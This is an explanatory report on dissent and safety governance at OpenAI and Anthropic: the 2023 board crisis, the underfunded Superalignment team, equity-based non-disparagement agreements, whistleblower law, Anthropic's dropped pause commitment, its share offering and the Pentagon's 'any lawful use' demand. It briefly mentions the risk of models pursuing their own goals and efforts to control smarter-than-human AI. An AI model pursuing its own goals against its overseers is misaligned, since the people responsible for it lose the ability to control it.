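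Some staff also felt pressure to sign, according to the Business Insider report. Once several hundred colleagues and most of the leadership had signed, anyone who held out would be conspicuous if Altman came back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, has said that he refused. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, citing a leak of information. The blogger thezvi, who recounts the dispute in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. His account is weak evidence that OpenAI punished people for not signing.

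All four motives favoured signing, so their effects cannot be measured separately. The abrupt, unexplained dismissal is probably enough to explain a large protest. It does less to explain why 97% signed, because people with so little information rarely agree so completely about whether to trust someone. The share sale and pressure from colleagues probably led many to sign who would otherwise have waited to hear the board's reasons.

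### Was the board right?

The directors did have reasons. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour, resistance to oversight, and lies that others in the company had begun to copy. In late 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The journalist Keach Hagey reported this in a book about OpenAI, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises. A part-time board relies heavily on its chief executive for information. If it cannot believe what he tells it about safety approvals, it cannot oversee safety, even if no single false statement causes harm.

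Altman disputes this account. At the trial he blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News). The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that trust between him and the old board had broken down, but concluded that none of his actions required his removal (Fortune, 2024). That leaves open whether the directors could reasonably have chosen to remove him anyway. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* did not settle the question either. It found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late.

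The stronger criticism is of how the directors handled the dismissal. Nadella, who could not get a clear explanation from them, called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed and had written a 52-page memo supporting this, but he later described the process as "rushed" and the board as inexperienced. He had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo, and he admitted that he knew only secondhand about a dispute he had included in it over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He also had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

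The directors' secrecy is easier to defend. Sutskever said he had kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". Altman's quick return suggests this fear was reasonable. The board might have kept more staff on its side by giving them specific examples, consulting Microsoft first or waiting for the share sale to close, but consulting Microsoft or waiting would have given Altman more time to find out and organise against it. The directors had serious grounds for acting, but they had not prepared for how the employees they needed to keep would react.

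Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Sutskever resigned that May. Many safety researchers also left that year, and the restrictive agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign became public.

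## OpenAI, 2024: safety researchers resign, and the agreements that kept leavers silent

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who headed the company's work on alignment, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend. Within a year both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

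### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that developers were aligning their models with methods that relied on human supervision, but people would not be able to reliably supervise a system much smarter than they were. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, test it, and then use vast amounts of computing power, or compute, to have it do much of the remaining work. The team gave itself four years, and OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

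The promise also helped OpenAI keep its researchers. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the promised compute was potentially worth more than $1 billion, and Leike told the magazine that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool", according to extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*.

A person familiar with the team told Fortune's Jeremy Kahn that OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20% (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). The pledge could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 total in each of the four years, a twentieth in each year, or very little until the last year. A fixed amount of compute would also become a small share of a fast-growing total. The table assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and doubled its total every year.

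| Reading of the promise | Share of all compute, July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in every year | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 5 units in every year | 5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 units | 1% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Four people told The New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Such a small share is consistent only with the last reading in the table, and OpenAI dissolved the team long before the fourth year.

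OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. Kahn's sources said that executives routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The New Yorker also reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputed.

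Most of these sources are anonymous, and the two reports may share some, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But Leike complained publicly about a shortage of compute, so there is little reason to doubt that the team got far less than it expected.

Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage got worse after Altman's return in November 2023, although another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never went back to work after helping to dismiss Altman, so the team lost the only member who, according to Kahn's sources, had enough influence to win arguments about compute.

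### Two resignations and a dissolved team

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. He wrote that he was confident the company would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned", on 15 May, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

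Two days later, Leike explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until they reached "a breaking point". His best-known charge was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the full thread, which thezvi reprints in *OpenAI* (2024), Leike also wrote that the company should put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He ended by urging his remaining colleagues to change the culture.

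Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman then published a longer statement that emphasised rigorous testing. They wrote that they did not yet know when future systems would meet their safety standard for release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They accepted delays in principle, but did not name any product or any test that would delay one.

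OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes was open to the change but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may be able to influence it earlier than a separate team could. But they no longer have their own budget or a leader whose job is to defend it.

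By thezvi's count, at least seven safety researchers left OpenAI in the six months to mid-May, including Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI dismissed two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, alleging leaks. Several more had left by August, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024). Not all of them left over safety, but the losses resemble Hirschman's example of the declining school, in which the people who care most leave first. The departures also left those who stayed with fewer allies in future arguments about compute.

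Some former employees would not say why they had left. William Saunders, who quit the Superalignment team in February, answered "no comment" when people asked him. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign away their right to criticise it.

### How the exit papers worked

Equity that has vested is pay that an employee has already earned, and technology workers normally assume that their employer cannot take it back. OpenAI made it conditional on silence. Piper explained how in posts that thezvi reprints, and in a second Vox report carried by North County Cruisers:

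1. New employees signed papers that set out the terms of their equity. One clause required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose all their equity, including the vested part. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, and nobody Piper interviewed had given the clause much thought.
2. When employees left, OpenAI sent them the release itself. It was a long contract that included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and a ban on disclosing the contract's terms.
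3. OpenAI pressed for a quick signature. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. A company representative told one person who asked for two more weeks that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".
4. One former employee refused and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then switched to a different threat, telling him that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed.

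The fourth step could cost leavers nearly as much as cancelling their equity, because they could sell it only in those sales. The step also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had not taken anyone's shares.

In return for signing, employees kept equity they had already earned. The hypothetical employee with $3.2 million in vested equity in November 2023 would have had to risk more than ten years' base salary to stay free to criticise the company. An employment lawyer told Piper that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual", and a court might well have refused to enforce the agreement. But few people would want to risk most of their savings on a court case against their former employer. OpenAI maintained that it never took back anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough to make most of the former employees sign.

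*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Some had taken jobs in AI policy or in testing models for safety. Because they could not disclose the agreements, outsiders could easily mistake their silence for approval of the company.

Other pressures also kept people quiet, perhaps more than the agreements did. Beth Barnes, who had signed one and later led research at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote in reply that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over researchers and their colleagues did more to restrain criticism. For instance, a lab could become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to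 be seen as neutral experts.

### Kokotajlo refuses to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on forecasting AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". Altman appeared to agree, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

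One of Kokotajlo's complaints was that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. But The New Yorker's later account supports Kokotajlo, and quotes another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, as saying that the review requirement "just was kind of completely ignored".

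Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. In an online exchange started by simeon_c, he estimated that this was about 85% of his family's net worth, which implies that they would have been left with about $300,000. He was giving up the money to be free to criticise OpenAI later, rather than to publish any particular secret. He did not yet know what he would say, and he was unsure whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

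Piper's first article mentioned his decision. The next day, 18 May, Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to equity. He invited former employees worried about their agreements to contact him. Four days later, Vox published documents that made his account harder to believe. Senior executives had signed exit papers containing the threat, as Gizmodo also reported. Altman had signed company documents in April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, though he may not have read those clauses.

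Staff questioned Altman and other executives at a meeting that same day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024).

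The press and the former employees who supplied the documents very likely deserve most of the credit for the change to OpenAI's exit agreements. The clause had existed since 2019, the company was still refusing to give leavers more time that spring, and it released most former staff only after the leak. Altman's first offer also required each worried person to approach him. OpenAI might have changed the agreements eventually without the publicity, since Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and Altman said that work on a fix was under way.

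This demand was also easier to meet than most others in this history. Every employee with equity had a personal reason to want the clause gone, whatever they thought about AI risk, and OpenAI lost no product or customer by removing it.

After OpenAI released one former employee from his agreement, he noticed that he was still bound not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he asked the company for permission before saying that it had released him.

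### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, "Right to Warn", asking AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Most were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Several current OpenAI employees kept their names off the letter because they feared retaliation. Sutskever and Leike did not sign it.

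The signers argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that they know things about the risks of their systems that the public does not, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to ‘human extinction’*. Employees could tell the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The letter made four demands:

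- an end to agreements that stop staff from criticising a company over risks;
- an anonymous way to report safety concerns;
- a culture that supports open criticism;
- no retaliation against people who criticise a company over risks, a demand also reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*.

OpenAI had already largely granted the first demand. It answered the second by pointing to an existing anonymous hotline, which would help only if the people receiving the reports acted on them. The last two demands are difficult for an outsider to check, because a company can announce that it welcomes criticism and still pass over a critic for promotion.

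Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, pointed out that whistleblower protections usually cover reports of illegal activity, but an AI company might take a serious risk without breaking any law. In July 2024, however, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities.

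### Whistleblower law for AI staff

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI whose whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger that could lead to a catastrophe. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, much as the letter's signers had asked.

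SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a forecaster like Kokotajlo might not qualify. It also does not protect employees who go to journalists, which is how the exit agreements became public. The law would also be a poor fit for Leike's complaint that OpenAI was neglecting research it would need for later models, because an employee might struggle to present that as a specific danger.

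Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it covered reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company had broken no law. The European Union's AI Act is narrower. It extends the EU's existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so it does less for an employee who sees a danger the Act does not address.

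SB 53 meets some of the letter's demands, but that does not prove that the letter or the resignations led to the law. Both did give legislators a well-documented example of a frontier lab using pay to silence former staff.

### Safety work after the resignations

No public evidence shows that the resignations led OpenAI to delay a product or give safety research more compute. Within two weeks of Leike's departure, OpenAI announced that it was training a new flagship model and forming a safety and security committee. The committee may have influenced later releases in ways outsiders cannot see.

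Late in 2024, OpenAI told Rosie Campbell that it was dissolving her group, the AGI Readiness Team. According to The Mendocino Voice's report of her testimony at the 2026 trial, she said the Superalignment team also ended around then, though reporters had described its dissolution in May 2024. OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, and she left. She testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

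In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", a collection of documents and insider accounts that raised further questions about the company's safety culture, according to Fortune (2025). By April 2026 OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation. When the magazine's reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning preventing human extinction or a similar disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

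An earlier episode reported in the same investigation suggests that the threat of resignations could sway OpenAI's leaders. In the company's early years, executives discussed raising money by getting national governments to compete for its technology. They dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought the prospect of losing staff had mattered more to Altman than the danger of a great-power war. Brockman has since said he was not serious about the idea.

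Those employees objected to a single plan before the company had committed to it, and OpenAI could keep them by abandoning it. Leike wanted a lasting change in how the company divided its compute and attention, which would have been a much larger concession. He had already resigned when he made his case in public, so OpenAI could no longer keep him by agreeing to the change. He soon joined Anthropic, a rival that other former OpenAI staff had founded after their own disputes with Altman.

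## Anthropic: a company founded by people who left over safety

Dario Amodei was one of the main people behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Most people who leave a lab over safety lose their influence on what it builds. So did Anthropic's founders, but they gained control of a competitor, like the unhappy parents in Hirschman's example of the declining school opening a school of their own.

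### Why the founders left

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several former employees said the group left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman. A Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima also describes disputes over power and credit. The Decoder, summarising Keach Hagey's reporting, describes Amodei trying to limit Greg Brockman's influence over the language models and feeling passed over for recognition and important meetings, including one with Barack Obama.

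The worry about safety can be sincere despite these rivalries, because someone who thinks a dangerous technology is in the wrong hands will want more control over it and will resent being shut out. But the rivalries suggest that better safety procedures alone would not have kept the group at OpenAI, because its members did not trust the people who would have carried them out. Amodei now prefers not to argue about the split. "We'll see who wins in the market," he said in June 2026, according to Business Today (2026), adding that the public would also judge.

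Anthropic gave researchers at OpenAI more leverage, because they could threaten to move to a lab that put more emphasis on safety. Jan Leike made that move in 2024. But OpenAI kept building, and Anthropic's founders had added another company to the race that worried them.

### Hiring for the mission

Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. The early group was small, and its members largely agreed with one another. By November 2026 the company had about 5,300 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to maintain its culture.

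Anthropic's interviewers have tried to screen for commitment. They reportedly ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would not welcome this. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but others can rehearse an answer. Some candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaching for Anthropic's interviews.

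Anthropic still pays very well. In August 2026 it advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, before equity. But when Meta tried to lure away leading researchers with enormous offers in 2025, Amodei would not match them, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Matching the offers might have kept a few valuable people, but it would also have shown other employees that they could get a raise by talking to a rival.

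The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each held about $19.9 billion in shares at the November 2026 offering price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. At that price, they would together give away about $111 billion and keep about $4 billion each. The pledge supports their claim that they are not motivated by money, but they still have an interest in the share price, since a higher price means more for their causes and for themselves.

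Staff can also anonymously report suspected violations of the company's safety policy, and those with ordinary security clearance can read its risk assessments without redactions. In February 2026 Anthropic added a way to ask informally about possible violations, as part of a policy against retaliation. These measures partly meet the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter's demands for anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, but they cover breaches of Anthropic's own policy, not every risk an employee might see. Outsiders cannot see whether a report through these channels has ever delayed a model.

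### Who stays and who moves

The best-known figures on staff loyalty come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses hiring in the technology industry. Its retention figures show how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the company two years later. A separate measure compares how many engineers each company hired with how many it lost, as OODA Loop reported in 2025.

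| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. In July 2025, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted.

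Anthropic was clearly attractive, but the figures do not show that its mission was the reason. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff, and Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar departing employees from joining a competitor. SignalFire's researchers called Anthropic "the hot new startup" and said some of the movement was to be expected. DeepMind also had more engineers to lose. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to judge because both companies were so small and new.

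The retention figure also covers an unusual group: people who joined by early 2023, when the company was small and many colleagues shared its founders' worries. It doesn't measure retention among the thousands who joined later, when the shares were already worth a great deal.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic's argument starts from the belief that others will build powerful AI with or without the company. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Amodei wrote that holding back would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" was to build carefully and succeed commercially.

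If that belief is right, being at the frontier lets a careful company attract researchers who would otherwise work for less careful ones, and give them the most capable models to study. The company can also show that a safeguard works without ruining the business, which makes the safeguard harder for rivals to refuse. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Governments are more likely to require a precaution that a successful company already takes, and they may listen more closely to a warning from a company that would lose money by acting on it.

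In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months (Anthropic, 2026). Eleven other companies have now done so, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union draw on the idea. To meet the policy's requirements, Anthropic built better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and some rivals have since added similar ones.

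Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit for the spread of these frameworks. METR, which evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to the labs, and the British government was also advocating it in 2023. OpenAI and DeepMind might have published similar frameworks without Anthropic's example. The filters are better evidence, because Anthropic had to spend money and effort on them and they restrict what its customers can do.

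### The case against

The main objection is that Anthropic's culture makes it easier for people who fear AI to help build it. A researcher who would be ashamed to work at an ordinary AI company can join Anthropic with a clear conscience, and will then spend years making a frontier lab more competitive. Even those who work only on safety make its products easier to sell. If they had not joined, some might have worked for regulators or independent testers, or campaigned for a slowdown.

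Some people in the AI safety community now see Anthropic as a threat. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think it is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September over safety.

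The case for staying in the race also lacks a criterion for when to leave it. It compares the risk if Anthropic continues with the risk if it stops and a less careful company takes its place. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Situation | Chance of catastrophe if Anthropic continues | Chance if it stops | What the argument recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak models, careless rivals | 5% | 10% | Continue |
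| Powerful models, careless rivals | 40% | 45% | Continue |
| Powerful models, but stopping persuades others to slow down | 40% | 30% | Stop |

In the second row, Anthropic would continue despite a 40% chance of catastrophe, because it expected its rivals to do slightly worse. The third row changes only the chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stops, and this reverses the decision. Nobody can measure that chance in advance, and the people estimating it work for a company that would lose most of its value if it stopped, so even their honest estimates may be biased towards continuing.

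Anthropic can reply that it accepted large losses for a principle in February 2026, when it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. The refusal is good evidence that commercial interest does not decide everything at the company. But it left Anthropic free to keep training more powerful models, and the objection is about whether Anthropic would ever stop doing that.

### The promise to halt

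The 2023 policy seemed to answer the objection, because it set conditions under which Anthropic would stop. It worked in steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model passed a set threshold, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level.
3. If its models were improving faster than it could put the safeguards in place, it had to stop training more powerful ones until it caught up.

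Anthropic wrote at the time that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, the company called its "commitment to pause" perhaps the policy's most notable feature and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

The commitment was never absolute. Williams and Freund explain that the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. Many people still understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

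On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to halt. It argued mainly that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it said, companies with weaker protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

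Anthropic also said its thresholds had proved much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and even a long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results. The strictest safeguards were probably beyond any single company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company had hoped governments would step in by this stage, but they had moved slowly.

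Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because passing one could force a costly halt. The company had faced a difficult judgement of this kind two weeks earlier, on 10 February, when it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet do the work of a junior AI researcher. It said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. It published a report on that risk anyway. The new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one.

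These are serious reasons, and the old policy probably was distorting the company's judgement. But the commitment had required relatively little of Anthropic while its models were weak, and the company removed it before the models reached the levels at which it might have had to stop. The critics were right that the main reason Anthropic gave was the same argument for continuing to compete that the commitment was meant to limit.

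The safety culture did not prevent the change and may have helped cause it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has worked on AI risk for years. He is married to Daniela Amodei, so he has a financial interest in the company's success, but his argument was about safety. He thought that Anthropic halting alone would do little good and that rigid rules were pulling effort away from more useful precautions. Staff debated whether goals would push the company as hard without the threat of a halt. Google employees who opposed Maven in 2018 could point to a plain conflict between the contract and their values, whereas people at Anthropic who shared a fear of AI could reasonably disagree about whether a promise to stop made anyone safer.

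### What replaced it

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguard if the cost is similar. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a summary of TIME's report, the company would consider a delay only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

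Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought a halt likely, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. They also valued the risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company. They still worried that Anthropic largely grades its own work and that other companies might copy the retreat without the new reporting. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also credited the company with honesty but concluded that it had basically given up on hard commitments.

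Anthropic's reasoning implies that the remedy is for all the labs to stop together. Williams and Freund argued that the company should therefore push harder for regulation than it had. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect the next month, contains commitments that apply if the company can be confident that other developers are meeting the same standards. It also repeats that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

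Anthropic's call for a joint pause fits the theory that a frontier lab can influence governments and rivals, and it carries more weight than the same call from a campaign group because of Anthropic's position. The call also requires little of the company until the others agree. A company that sincerely wants a joint pause and one that only wants to appear responsible would both make the call and keep building in the meantime. Outsiders could tell them apart by how much the company spends on lobbying for a pause, or by what it gives up to get one.

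### The share offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, and raised about $81 billion. At that price, its staff held an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of roughly $44 million per employee. Individual holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early hires held $100 million or more.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with the average holding could therefore sell $4.4 million of shares at once and $15.4 million later, leaving $24.2 million tied to the share price. If news of a delayed model cut the price by 10% before this person had sold anything, they would lose $4.4 million, more than ten years' salary at the top of the range Anthropic advertised for staff engineers. The comparable loss for the OpenAI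 employee in 2023 was about $640,000.

The same money could make dissent easier. An employee who sold the first 10% may never need to work again, and can resign or speak out without worrying about the mortgage. Before the offering, the equity was a reason to stay quiet and wait. Its effect on dissent now depends largely on whether newly rich employees who disagree with the company use that freedom or stay for the remaining 90%.

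Investors also put pressure on the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, against shareholders' profits. It warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that some people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). At the stock exchange, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, which is a stronger commitment than any in the written policy. Mowshowitz interpreted the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that its business would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

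The main structural protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however much of their wealth they give away. Employees have their own class of shares, which carries votes on only a few matters.

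Anthropic's seven founders can also dissolve the Trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that Anthropic's founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control, for example in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests.

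## The Pentagon's demand in early 2026: Anthropic refuses, OpenAI signs

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day, then renegotiated part of it after staff and customers objected.

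### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier lab to put models on the government's classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and in July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

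Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had committed in advance never to support these two uses, which were its red lines. The red lines existed only in the written terms, since Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude or block a forbidden use.

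In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to the whole industry by requiring "any lawful use" terms in all of his department's contracts for AI services, which let the customer use a model for anything the law permits.

Amodei objected to domestic surveillance because he thought the law permits too much of it. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. One such record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine millions of them into a picture of each person's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be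 critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's contractors. That label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

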